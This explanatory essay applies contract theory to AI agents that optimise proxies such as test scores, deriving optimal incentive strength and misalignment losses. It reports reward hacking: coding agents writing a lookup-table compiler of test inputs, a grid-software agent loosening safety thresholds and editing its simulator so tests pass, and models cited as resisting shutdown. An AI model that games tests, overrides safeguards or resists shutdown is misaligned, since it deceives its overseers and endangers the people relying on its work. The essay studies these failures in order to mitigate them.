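# Contracting with an AI that optimises a misaligned proxy: when to invest in performance and when in alignment

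## The principal, the AI agent and the proxy

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, whose goals differ from its own. Economists first studied it in relationships between people, such as shareholders and managers, clients and lawyers, or employers and staff. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defined the relationship as a contract under which the principal engages someone to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to them. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, now do much of this work. A principal who delegates to one must decide how strongly to reward the measure it pursues, and whether to spend on making it more capable or on bringing its objective closer to the principal's real goal.

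A firm that hands its programming to an AI wants software that works and that its engineers can still understand and change in two years' time. It has no quick way to score that, so it scores the share of automated tests that the code passes. The firm is the principal, the AI is the agent, and the test score is the proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for the principal's goal. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, argues that every automatic check on code is a proxy, because nobody can measure intent directly and people often cannot state their own intent in full until a counterexample shows what they left out. Some of the programming tasks the team examined came with tests that required a typo in the output, so an AI that spelled the word correctly would have failed.

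An agent can score well on tests and still fall far short of the goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads a data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which tried each feature on its own. A second, hidden set combined the same features as a real user would and required nothing beyond the written specification. Every leading agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests and did worse on the hidden ones. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size was a loose predictor. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs.

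Hidden tests still check only that the program runs correctly, which is half of what the firm wants. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected many that had passed the automated grader. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed that the projects had in fact merged, so expert judgement of the goal is itself noisy. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. This benchmark is a closer proxy for the goal, but still an imperfect one.

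### Hidden action and the first-best

In economics, a contract is any rule, fixed in advance, that links what the agent does or achieves to its reward, payment or permissions. The simplest kind is linear, meaning that the agent earns a constant amount for each unit of the proxy. This amount is the incentive strength, β. For the coding AI, β is the reward for each additional test the code passes.

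The firm rewards results because the AI's action is hidden. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) count an action as hidden whenever the principal is unable or unwilling to keep track of it. The AI's action can therefore be hidden even if a log records every edit, because a firm that read every edit would save little by delegating.

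Their worked example fits the coding firm if we relabel it. The agent can do nothing, which costs nothing and produces nothing. It can do a quick job at a cost of 1, with an even chance of producing software worth 1 or 7 to the firm, for an average of 4. Or it can do a thorough job at a cost of 2, which produces the better software five times in six, for an average of 6. Welfare is the value of the work minus its real costs and any harm it does, so it is 3 for the quick job and 4 for the thorough one. Payments between the two sides cancel out. A principal who could see and dictate everything the agent does would order the thorough job. Economists call this best attainable outcome the first-best.

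Since the firm cannot dictate what the agent does, it offers the agent a share of the software's value. The thorough job adds 2 to the expected value and 1 to the agent's cost, so the agent does it only if its share is at least half. With a half share, the firm keeps 3 of the 4 units of welfare. A contract that pays the agent 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise leaves the firm with 3.5. Under both contracts, the agent does the thorough job and gets the rest of the welfare.

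Now suppose that the agent is an AI and its reward is a number in a training program. The firm can credit the AI with the full value of the software at no cost. The AI does the thorough job, and the firm pays the running cost of 2 and keeps all 4. Hidden action would then cost the firm nothing. However, this example assumes that the firm can reward the value of the software, and a real firm can reward only the tests.

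### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that that gap is more than a drafting error. In reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by scoring the actions it tries, a reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation. The paper treats this function as a contract between designer and machine. The ideal would be a complete contingent contract, which would align the agent perfectly by fixing its reward for every action in every state of the world. Lawyers and economists gave up on that ideal for human contracts decades ago, and most of their reasons also apply to AI.

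People cannot foresee every contingency, and trying to foresee more may not be worth the time. Some things matter but no court could verify them. Similarly, no known training method can get an AI to learn some rewards. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. The coding firm faces all of these problems. It did not foresee that a customer would paste a whole novel into the search box, it did not want to pay for a test of every pair of features, and nobody knows how to test whether a newcomer will find code clear. OpenAI ran into the problem when it rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing video game. The AI circled around a cluster of targets, scored highly and never finished the race.

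If no reward function is complete, the useful task is choosing well among imperfect ones. Economists already use multitask incentive theory to study work that a principal can measure only in part. Under this theory, weaker rewards for the measurable part are often better.

Human contracts are incomplete too, but they mostly work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the example of a worker who is paid by the box to carry boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way one day, the worker walks round it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law, custom, reputation and embarrassment supply the missing term. A robot that learned the route in an empty room, and was rewarded only for moving boxes, knocks the vase over. The contrast is less stark for today's language models, which came after the paper and learn many human conventions from their training text. But the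 lookup-table compiler is a similar failure, because any programmer would have known, without a clause saying so, that it was not what the customer ordered.

### Three things called a contract with an AI

The word covers three different arrangements, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

The training reward is the scoring rule a developer uses to shape the model. It does not have to be promised or enforced by a court, because the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. After training, the reward no longer applies, and only the tendencies it produced remain.

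The firm sets the AI's permissions at deployment. It decides which files the AI may edit, whether the AI may alter the tests or merge its own work, and how much it may spend. Lawyers would call these permissions the agent's authority. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, illustrates how vague this authority usually is with a user who tells an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform but doesn't specify the platform, customers or methods. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), wider permissions reduce the time the principal spends reviewing but let more actions go wrong.

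The customer pays the company that supplies the model, under an ordinary contract. Suppliers mostly charge by the token (a fragment of text that language models read and write) or by flat subscription. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue that charging per token encourages wordiness and a flat fee encourages cheap, mediocre work. They prefer paying for outcomes. They describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues on a supplier that might quietly send a customer's task to a weaker model than the customer expects. Under the best contract, the customer paid 3 cents for a long answer and had a stronger model inspect a short one, paying 47 cents if it compared well. The customer did 14% better than under the nearest simpler contract. However, length is a crude proxy that a supplier could easily learn to inflate.

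Controlling one of these arrangements does not give control over the others. In the basic model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), the owner of a firm chooses how much computing capacity to delegate to the AI but must take its reward rule as given. The owner knows exactly what the AI is maximising, but cannot enforce how it divides that capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task that earns it a higher proxy score. A business that rents its AI from a supplier is usually in a similar position, unless it pays for checks on the work.

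### How an AI differs from an employee

An employer generally has to pay staff for more effort, whereas reward in training is free to give. Reward also has no natural scale, because doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best if the AI's objective contains nothing else. β matters only when the objective also includes something to trade off against reward, such as a charge for computing or a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour.

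Contract models normally let the agent walk away, so the principal must offer enough to keep it. In the example from Dütting and colleagues, the agent walks away by choosing to do nothing. An AI is not paid a wage that it could refuse, and it cannot leave for another employer, but its supplier has other customers and can raise the price.

The real cost of the work is compute, meaning processor time and the energy it consumes. An AI's capability, k, is how efficiently it turns these resources into action, and its inverse, c = 1/k, is the cost parameter in the formal models. Researchers disagree about whether an AI skimps on compute as an employee might skimp on effort. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, stress that most people dislike work, whereas designers can, at least in principle, give an AI a reward function without that dislike. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect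 AI agents to economise anyway, because the companies behind them do. They point to a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, traced the decline to two changes: the model now decided how long to think, and its default effort setting was medium. The two positions are compatible, because an AI has whatever aversion to effort its makers build in, and makers who pay for its compute have a reason to build some in.

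The largest difference is that a developer can change an AI agent's objective by retraining it, whereas an employer takes a worker's tastes more or less as they are and designs pay around them. Because retraining is possible, a principal dealing with an AI can consider spending on alignment. But the developer's control is limited. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a conflict of interest becomes possible once training on a given reward has begun, and Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to shut them down. The developer also cannot be sure what objective the training has produced.

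### Whether an AI has preferences to contract with

Profit shares, bonuses and fines all appeal to the agent's self-interest, and Kolt doubts that an AI has any. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money." Giving an AI self-interest could make matters worse because, as the philosopher Matthew Oliver observes, a program that cared about its own resources would have the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve.

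The usual reply is that the models don't require the AI to have an inner life. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a study of long-lived personal assistants, includes a term for how much the AI values the future but takes no position on whether the AI feels anything about it. The paper claims only that the AI behaves as if it discounted later rewards, and that an experimenter can measure this. The rest of the theory likewise requires only behaviour that one can describe as maximising something.

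How far real systems meet that requirement is unsettled. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Mazeika and colleagues in which language models chose much as the textbook maximiser would, and work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that disputes whether such models' preferences are stable or steerable. This doubt matters most for attempts to motivate a finished model with promises. It matters much less for training, which pushes behaviour towards the reward whether or not the model cares about it, and hardly at all for paying the supplier, since it is a company and cares about money.

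Kolt also argues that much of the harm AI agents do comes from incompetence, which no incentive cures, and this complaint is harder to set aside than the first. The *SpecBench* results can partly be read this way. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden tests reward hacking, yet they found a larger gap in weaker models, as one would expect if part of it came from an inability to make the features work together. Inability would not explain a lookup table of test inputs, however. A firm that confuses incompetence with misalignment will buy a more capable AI when it needs a better-aligned one, or the reverse.

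### Misalignment loss and alignment cost

Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of delegation into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and a residual loss, which is the value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. A similar division works for an AI. Misalignment loss is the welfare lost because the AI pursues the proxy instead of the goal. The coding firm suffers this loss when a module passes its tests but fails in use, or when the AI writes code that engineers are afraid to change. Alignment cost is what the firm gives up to reduce that loss, in money, compute, time or performance. It includes the hidden tests, the reviewers' hours, the extra training, and the speed lost when the firm bars the AI from using a useful but risky tool.

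Suppose a perfectly aligned AI would deliver software worth $100,000, and an AI trained only on the visible tests delivers software worth $70,000 at the same running cost. The misalignment loss is $30,000. If the firm spends $10,000 on hidden tests and review and the loss falls to $12,000, the spending and the remaining loss total $22,000, so the firm is $8,000 better off. If removing the last $12,000 of loss would cost another $15,000, the firm does better to accept an AI that is still somewhat misaligned.

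## How a flawed measure weakens the best incentive

A firm chooses how strongly to reward the proxy, and that choice partly determines how much it loses to misalignment. Economists worked out the best choice for human agents in the early 1990s. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Baker (1992) and Feltham and Xie (1994) studied measures that push the agent towards the wrong mix of actions. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, reduced this work to a two-task model that takes a few lines of algebra.

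### Deriving the best incentive

Suppose the coding AI divides its effort between making features run correctly (a₁) and keeping the code clear (a₂). Each unit of a₁ adds f₁ to the value of the software and each unit of a₂ adds f₂, so the total value is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, or f·a for short. The proxy weights the same actions by g₁ and g₂, so the score is g·a. One can draw f and g as arrows on a graph with one task on each axis.

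The cost of effort is ½(a₁² + a₂²), or ½|a|², where |a| is the length of the arrow a, so each extra unit of work on a task costs more than the one before. By assumption, the AI's objective includes this cost, since β would otherwise make no difference. Capability is fixed at k = 1.

The AI earns β for each unit of the score, so it maximises β(g·a) − ½|a|². One more unit of a₁ brings in βg₁ of reward and costs a₁, so the AI stops where a₁ = βg₁. By the same reasoning, a₂ = βg₂. Together:

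a = βg

So the AI's action always lies along the proxy's arrow, and β determines only how far along it goes.

Welfare is the value of the work minus its cost. The reward itself drops out, as payments did in the earlier example. Putting a = βg into the value and the cost gives:

W(β) = β(f·g) − ½β²|g|²

The gain grows in proportion to β and the cost grows with its square, so if the proxy is at all useful, welfare rises to a peak and then falls. The peak comes where one more unit of β adds as much value as cost:

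β* = f·g / |g|²

At this strength, welfare is (f·g)² / 2|g|². Since f·g equals |f||g|cosθ, where θ is the angle between the two arrows, the length of g cancels:

W* = ½|f|²cos²θ

The first-best action is a = f, which gives welfare of ½|f|². The proxy therefore delivers a fraction cos²θ of first-best welfare and loses a fraction sin²θ, which is the misalignment s. The misalignment loss is ½|f|²s.

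### A worked example

Suppose a unit of correctness is worth 3 and a unit of clarity is worth 4, so that f = (3, 4) and the first-best is 12.5. Here is how five proxies perform when the firm chooses the best reward strength for each.

| Proxy (g) | Best strength (β*) | AI's action | Welfare | Misalignment (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4): the goal itself | 1 | (3, 4) | 12.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1): tests and a clarity review | 3.5 | (3.5, 3.5) | 12.25 | 0.02 |
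| (1, 0): tests only | 3 | (3, 0) | 4.5 | 0.64 |
| (10, 0): tests only, ten points each | 0.3 | (3, 0) | 4.5 | 0.64 |
| (4, −3): unrelated to the goal | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

A review that weights clarity and correctness equally is slightly wrong, because clarity is worth more. But the firm loses only 0.25 from this error, compared with 8 from ignoring clarity altogether. Most of the benefit comes from measuring the neglected task at all, not from getting its weight exactly right.

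Suppose the firm uses the tests-only proxy and doubles β from 3 to 6, hoping to get more out of the AI. The AI then does 6 units of work on correctness, which are worth 18 and cost 18, so welfare is zero. At β = 8, the work is worth 24 and costs 32, so the firm would have been better off without the AI.

With any partly aligned proxy, doubling the reward from its best strength, β*, wipes out the whole gain. A 50% error in either direction loses a quarter of the gain, and a 10% error loses 1%. Even a very weak reward leaves welfare above zero, but there is no limit to the damage a very strong one can do, so a firm unsure of β* should worry more about rewarding the proxy too much than too little.

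### Why β can correct scale but not direction

The formula for β* can also be written as (|f|/|g|) × cosθ. Gibbons calls the first factor scaling and the second alignment. If a supplier changes its test report from one point per feature to ten, the same work raises the AI's score ten times as much. The firm offsets this by cutting β to a tenth, and the AI acts exactly as it did before. Changing β can't correct the direction of the AI's effort, because under the tests-only proxy every β gives an action of the form (β, 0), which includes no work on clarity.

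Whether a flawed proxy calls for a weaker reward depends on what is wrong with it. Suppose the tests credit each unit of correctness at its true value of 3 and give no credit for clarity, so that g = (3, 0). Then β* is 1, the same as for a perfect proxy. The firm loses the value of clarity, but a weaker reward would not bring it back, because in this model work on one task takes nothing away from the other.

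The best incentive does weaken when the score counts useless work. Let a₂ now be special handling for the test inputs, which raises the score but does nothing for customers. If f = (3, 0) and g = (3, 4), the angle is the same as before, about 53 degrees, and the firm again gets 36% of the first-best. But β* falls to 0.36, because most of the extra effort from a stronger reward would be wasted.

Sometimes the extra work is harmful. Suppose the special handling damages the software, so that f = (3, −4), while the score credits both actions equally, so that g = (1, 1). At β = 1 the AI does one unit of each, which destroys 1 unit of value and costs another 1. Every positive reward lowers welfare, so the best β that isn't negative is 0. The formula gives β* = −½, a penalty for passing tests, but the AI could avoid the penalty by failing them all. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if an agent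 can lower its measured performance for free, it makes sense to offer no incentive at all.

The firm would do better to fix the proxy. If it stops the special handling from affecting the score, so that g = (1, 0), it can set β to 3 and get welfare of 4.5.

A high correlation between the proxy and the goal does not show that the proxy is worth rewarding. Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying this point and illustrates it with a company's accounting earnings and share price. The two are highly correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, and a manager whose pay depends on them will neglect the long run. Similarly, easy projects may tend both to pass their tests and to be easy to maintain. The firm can learn little from that correlation about what an AI will do to a hard project once it is rewarded for passing tests.

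### Noise and the agent's attitude to risk

Scores also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. A test may fail because a server was slow, and two reviewers may disagree about the same code. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, therefore describes a performance measure by its distortion, which is how far it steers effort in the wrong direction, and its risk, which comes from this kind of noise.

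Noise matters in the standard model because people dislike pay that depends on luck, so employers must compensate them for it. Let σ² be the variance of the score and r the strength of the agent's dislike of risk. If the noise follows a bell curve and r doesn't change with the agent's wealth, the necessary compensation is ½rβ²σ². Subtracting this from welfare and finding the peak again gives:

β* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

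W* = ½|f|² × cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

Feltham and Xie derived the formula for welfare. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, separated it into three factors: first-best welfare, the share left after distortion and the share left after risk. For the tests-only proxy with rσ² = 1, the best incentive strength falls from 3 to 1.5 and welfare falls from 4.5 to 2.25.

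A principal may have to choose between a precise but misaligned measure and a noisy one that is nearly aligned. METR's study of maintainers showed that reviewers are noisy. Even if the tests have no noise, the combined measure (1, 1) gives higher welfare as long as its rσ² is below about 3.4. At that level, risk removes nearly two-thirds of the welfare the combined measure would give without noise.

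Noise may matter much less for an AI. It enters the formulas only when multiplied by r, which measures how strongly a person prefers a steady income. An AI in training has no income to protect, and it is usually trained to maximise average reward. If it acts to maximise that average, r is zero and the noise term disappears. In *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) assume by default that both people and machines are indifferent to risk, and they suggest that programmed agents may be "hyper-rational". But that suggestion is a guess about how consistent such agents are, and a perfectly consistent agent can still dislike risk. Noise also matters in a way the formulas leave out, because a developer needs more trials to learn from a noisy score than from a precise one. And if the contract is with the supplier, a small company may dislike risk as much as an employee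 does.

Because of the noise term, the theory predicts weaker incentives where outcomes are more uncertain. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, reports that empirical research had found only weak support for this prediction, even for people.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if the agent can waste resources on inflating its score, the best incentive can be exactly what it would be with noise. Suppose the tests-only example has a third action that is worth nothing to the firm but raises the score by h per unit. The denominator of β* becomes |g|² + h², with h² in place of rσ². With h = 1, the best strength is again 1.5 and welfare is again 2.25, although the score contains no noise and the AI is indifferent to risk. A firm that drops the noise term because its agent is an AI should therefore check how easily that AI can inflate its score.

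### How a reward for one task can starve another

So far, work on correctness has not affected work on clarity. But if both draw on the same limited compute or attention, rewarding one reduces the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with schoolteachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or the ability to write and speak well. Critics of such schemes argued that a fixed wage would be better.

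Suppose each unit of work on correctness raises the cost of the next unit of work on clarity by γ, and the other way round. The tests measure only correctness, and the AI does some work on clarity without being rewarded for it. Leaving out noise, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best incentive becomes:

β* = f₁ − γf₂ = 3 − 4γ

Each unit of work on correctness displaces γ units of work on clarity, each worth 4. When the tasks don't compete (γ = 0), β* is 3, as before. It falls to 1 when γ is ½ and to zero when γ is ¾. If the tasks help each other, as when clear code is easier to get right, γ is negative and the reward should be above 3. So the firm needs to know how the unmeasured task interacts with the measured one before it sets the reward for either.

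In an extreme case, flat pay is best even if the measure is perfectly precise and the agent is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a contractor renovating a home, who divides a single pool of attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the owner can't. They assume that the contractor enjoys the work enough to do a certain amount without a bonus, and that the job is worthless if the contractor puts no care into it.

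Suppose the contractor will willingly put in 4 units of effort, divided between speed and care, and the value of the job is the product of the two amounts. Under a fixed fee the contractor has no reason to prefer one split over another, so the owner can ask for 2 units of each and get a value of 4. If the owner adds even a small bonus for finishing early, the contractor puts all the effort into speed, because only speed earns the bonus, and the job is worth zero. A penalty for speed also makes the job worth zero, because the contractor then puts no effort into speed.

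This result depends on both the unpaid effort and the willingness to follow instructions. An AI trained from scratch on a score, like the boat-racing program, has neither, and it would learn nothing useful if it received the same reward whatever it did. A language model that has already learned to follow requests is more like the contractor. It will usually try to write clear code when asked, and heavy training on test scores could erode that habit. The case for a weak reward, or none, is strongest when a firm's AI already does the unmeasured task tolerably well.

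Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with several observations. Home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts, where the buyer can specify and check quality, often do. But they concede that home-owners also change their plans more often, which would make such clauses hard to enforce. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant bears the loss in its value, so a strong reward for sales is safer there. Gibbons cites a contrasting case, a firm that installed car windscreens and switched from salaries to piece rates. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the scheme attracted faster workers. The job was narrow and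 easy to monitor, so workers had little else to neglect in pursuit of the reward.

The principal can also protect an unmeasured task without weakening the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it helps to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. The coding firm could reward one AI for passing tests and have a second AI, which is not rewarded for the tests, tidy the code. Restricting what the agent may do can also substitute for incentives, as can the choice of agent. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) argue in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* that an agent with different preferences can be the better choice.

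### Does the reward have to be linear?

The derivation assumed a linear contract, in which each extra point on the score earns the same reward. Linear contracts are not generally the best. Gibbons recounts James Mirrlees's 1974 proof that a single threshold, with high pay above it and low pay below, can beat the best linear contract. If the threshold and the low pay are both low enough, the agent almost always receives the high pay, and so bears little risk, but still works hard to avoid the low pay.

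The advantage disappears when the agent can watch its score as it works. A salesperson who meets the year's quota in October has no reason to work in November. In 1987 Holmstrom and Milgrom showed, under strong assumptions about noise and preferences, that a linear contract is best if the agent acts continuously and sees its running total. An AI that runs the tests after every edit is in a similar position to that agent.

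Thresholds also encourage gambling. An AI that is rewarded only if 95% of the tests pass, and is stuck at 90%, loses nothing by trying a reckless rewrite. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies an agent that can freely add randomness to its output. If the agent is indifferent to risk and the principal cannot fine it, a linear contract earns the principal the most. These conditions are more realistic for an AI than for most employees.

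Changing the shape of the reward cannot reduce the misalignment loss in the two-task model. Whatever the reward for a given score, the AI will reach that score in the way that minimises its costs, which with this cost function always lies along the proxy's arrow. A threshold, a bonus or a sliding scale can move the AI along the line from (0, 0) through (3, 0), but not off it. The linear contract already reaches the best point on that line. To do better, the firm needs a different score or a second one.

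### Does the cost have to be quadratic?

The assumption about cost matters more. The formula ½|a|² makes every task equally costly and independent of the others, and Budde notes that most of these models adopt it purely for convenience. He replaced it with a general quadratic cost, which lets tasks differ in difficulty and make each other easier or harder. It also approximates any smooth cost that rises at an increasing rate, at least for small changes.

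In Budde's example, only the first task has value, so f = (1, 0), and the measure credits both tasks equally, so g = (1, 1). The angle between them is 45 degrees, and the standard formula predicts that the principal gets half of the first-best. Budde then supposes that the tasks help each other, so that doing some of one reduces the effort needed for the other. The principal would now want some of the second task too, in a ratio of two to one. The measure still produces equal amounts of each, but this is now closer to the mix the principal wants, and the principal gets three-quarters of the first-best. If the tasks hinder each other to the same degree, Budde's formula gives a quarter.

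With the same goal and the same proxy, a firm can therefore lose a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the first-best, depending on how much effort the tasks require. The squared cosine still gives the right answer if one first redefines the tasks so that they are independent and require equal effort, then measures the angle between the redrawn arrows. But the redefined tasks are mixtures, such as "more of the second and less of the first", that a manager wouldn't recognise. To work out the misalignment, a firm needs to know both what its tests check and how much effort the AI needs for each thing that raises its score.

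Unequal costs alone can make a large difference. In this example, the goal and measure are the same as before, the tasks are independent, and the second task is the useless special handling for test inputs. When the two tasks cost the same, the firm gets half of the first-best. If the cost of the special handling falls to a tenth, the AI does ten times as much of it as of the real work, and the firm's share falls to one-eleventh.

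## What happens when an AI optimises the proxy harder

In the two-task model, the AI stops working once another point on the score is no longer worth the effort. A firm that sets β well is therefore never worse off than it would be without the AI. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when effort has no downside for the AI and it keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can.

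### A proxy that leaves something out

In the model, the world has L attributes, x = (x₁, …, x_L), and the principal values all of them, so utility U(x) rises with each one. Scarce resources limit the possible states to those with C(x) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so once resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute xᵢ has a minimum value, bᵢ. The principal's proxy depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and rises with each of those. The AI changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

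By Theorem 1, if the world settles at some state x*, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its floor (xᵢ* = bᵢ). If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the AI could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the world would not yet have settled at x*.

Ending at the floor isn't always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

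Suppose the platform starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. As the AI raises the proxy, utility can climb as high as 20. But the AI continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

Theorem 2 says when the loss has no such limit. It concerns the set of states that are possible and give the principal at least some utility u:

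{x : C(x) ≤ 0 and U(x) ≥ u}

The condition is that this set is compact for every u. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction leads to a state that is impossible or has utility below u. The theorem is that the condition holds if and only if, for every u and every incomplete proxy, fully optimising the proxy ends with utility of u or less whenever the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

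If the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, one of those states has the highest proxy score. From there, if the floor leaves room, the AI can still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a named one. The new score is higher than that of any state in the set, so the AI must end up outside the set, where utility is below u. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set is not compact, some proxy leads the AI along a path on which utility keeps returning to at least u.

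The paper presents the recommendation system as a case of Theorem 2, but the system's losses are limited. Its resource use is a sum of squares, which rises with each attribute only when that attribute is above zero. Once well-being falls below zero, reducing it further would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the AI would have no reason to do it.

In a slightly changed version of the coding firm's problem, the loss is unlimited. Suppose correctness and clarity are each measured from some normal level, their sum can be at most zero, and a level x of either is worth 1 − e⁻ˣ. Each unit of clarity then matters more the less clear the code is. The firm starts with clear but faulty code, and the proxy counts only correctness.

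| Correctness | Clarity | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −146.4 |

The result depends on the proxy omitting clarity entirely. If the proxy valued both correctness and clarity in the right way but gave correctness double weight, the AI would stop at a correctness of 0.35, and utility would be −0.12. As in the two-task model, an omission lowers utility far more than a wrong weight does. The result also requires a low floor and an AI that optimises to the end, so it fails if effort is costly or training stops early.

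### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the AI to change anything the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the named attributes correctly. If the recommendation system must keep diversity and well-being at 6, it can raise revenue and engagement to 3.7 each, and utility rises from 16 to 19.5. This remedy is difficult to apply because the AI must leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

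The other remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the principal names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, (∂U/∂xᵢ)/(∂C/∂xᵢ), which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute i. In the example this equals 1/(2xᵢ), so at the start it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.083 for the other two. The designers' proxy was therefore right at the start and became wrong only when all four attributes reached 5.

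Theorem 3 guarantees that a proxy chosen this way improves utility near the current state if the AI wastes no resources. Without that assumption, the AI might destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The AI must also move slowly compared with the updates and not obstruct them. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but the principal must keep track of how much each attribute matters, including those it left out because they were hard to measure.

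### Proxies that are only slightly wrong

A proxy can also fail without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an AI that must pass through an unpleasant preparatory stage to reach a goal. Suppose the true reward is −1 for each step of preparation and 20 for reaching the goal, and a chance to start preparing comes about once every hundred steps. An AI that takes every chance averages about 0.19 per step. If the proxy instead gives preparation a reward of 1, perhaps because people tend to approve of it, the AI prepares forever. Its true reward then averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

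The true and proxy rewards here are almost parallel, with a misalignment s of about 0.01. In the two-task model, an error that small would reduce welfare by about 1% of its first-best level, because effort shifts smoothly as the proxy's direction changes. Here the AI chooses between a few very different behaviours, and a small error can switch it from the best to the worst. So s reliably predicts losses only when behaviour changes gradually.

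In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers consider an AI that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy for outcomes. In their example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The firm could forbid both tricks once it knew of them, but there are too many others to list.

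They prove a lower bound on how much information about the principal's preferences a safe proxy must contain, and suggest that for a coding agent this could be millions or billions of terabytes. But they assume that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or at most about others in the same cluster. Real preferences are much more regular, since anyone who wants to avoid one blackout wants to avoid nearly all of them. The figure is therefore weak evidence about a model that has already learned a lot about what people want.

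Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information a proxy can contain, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation that together do better than not using the AI. This resembles the earlier finding that a weak reward for a partly aligned proxy always leaves welfare above zero, but it doesn't establish how much optimisation is safe.

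### Why an AI neglects what nobody measures

Most language models do some useful things that no score rewards. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI that partly follows the score and partly shares the principal's goal. Let fᵢ be the true worth of quality i and gᵢ its weight in the score, which is zero if nobody measures it. The AI acts as if the quality were worth:

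vᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)fᵢ

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the score drives the AI's behaviour. Wang and Huang call vᵢ the effective weight and Dᵢ = vᵢ/fᵢ the distortion index. The index is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one.

The AI has a fixed budget of effort, and effort on each quality has diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than in the first-best, and that total value is lower than in the first-best. If the qualities with the lowest index got more effort than in the first-best, all the others would too, and total effort would exceed the budget.

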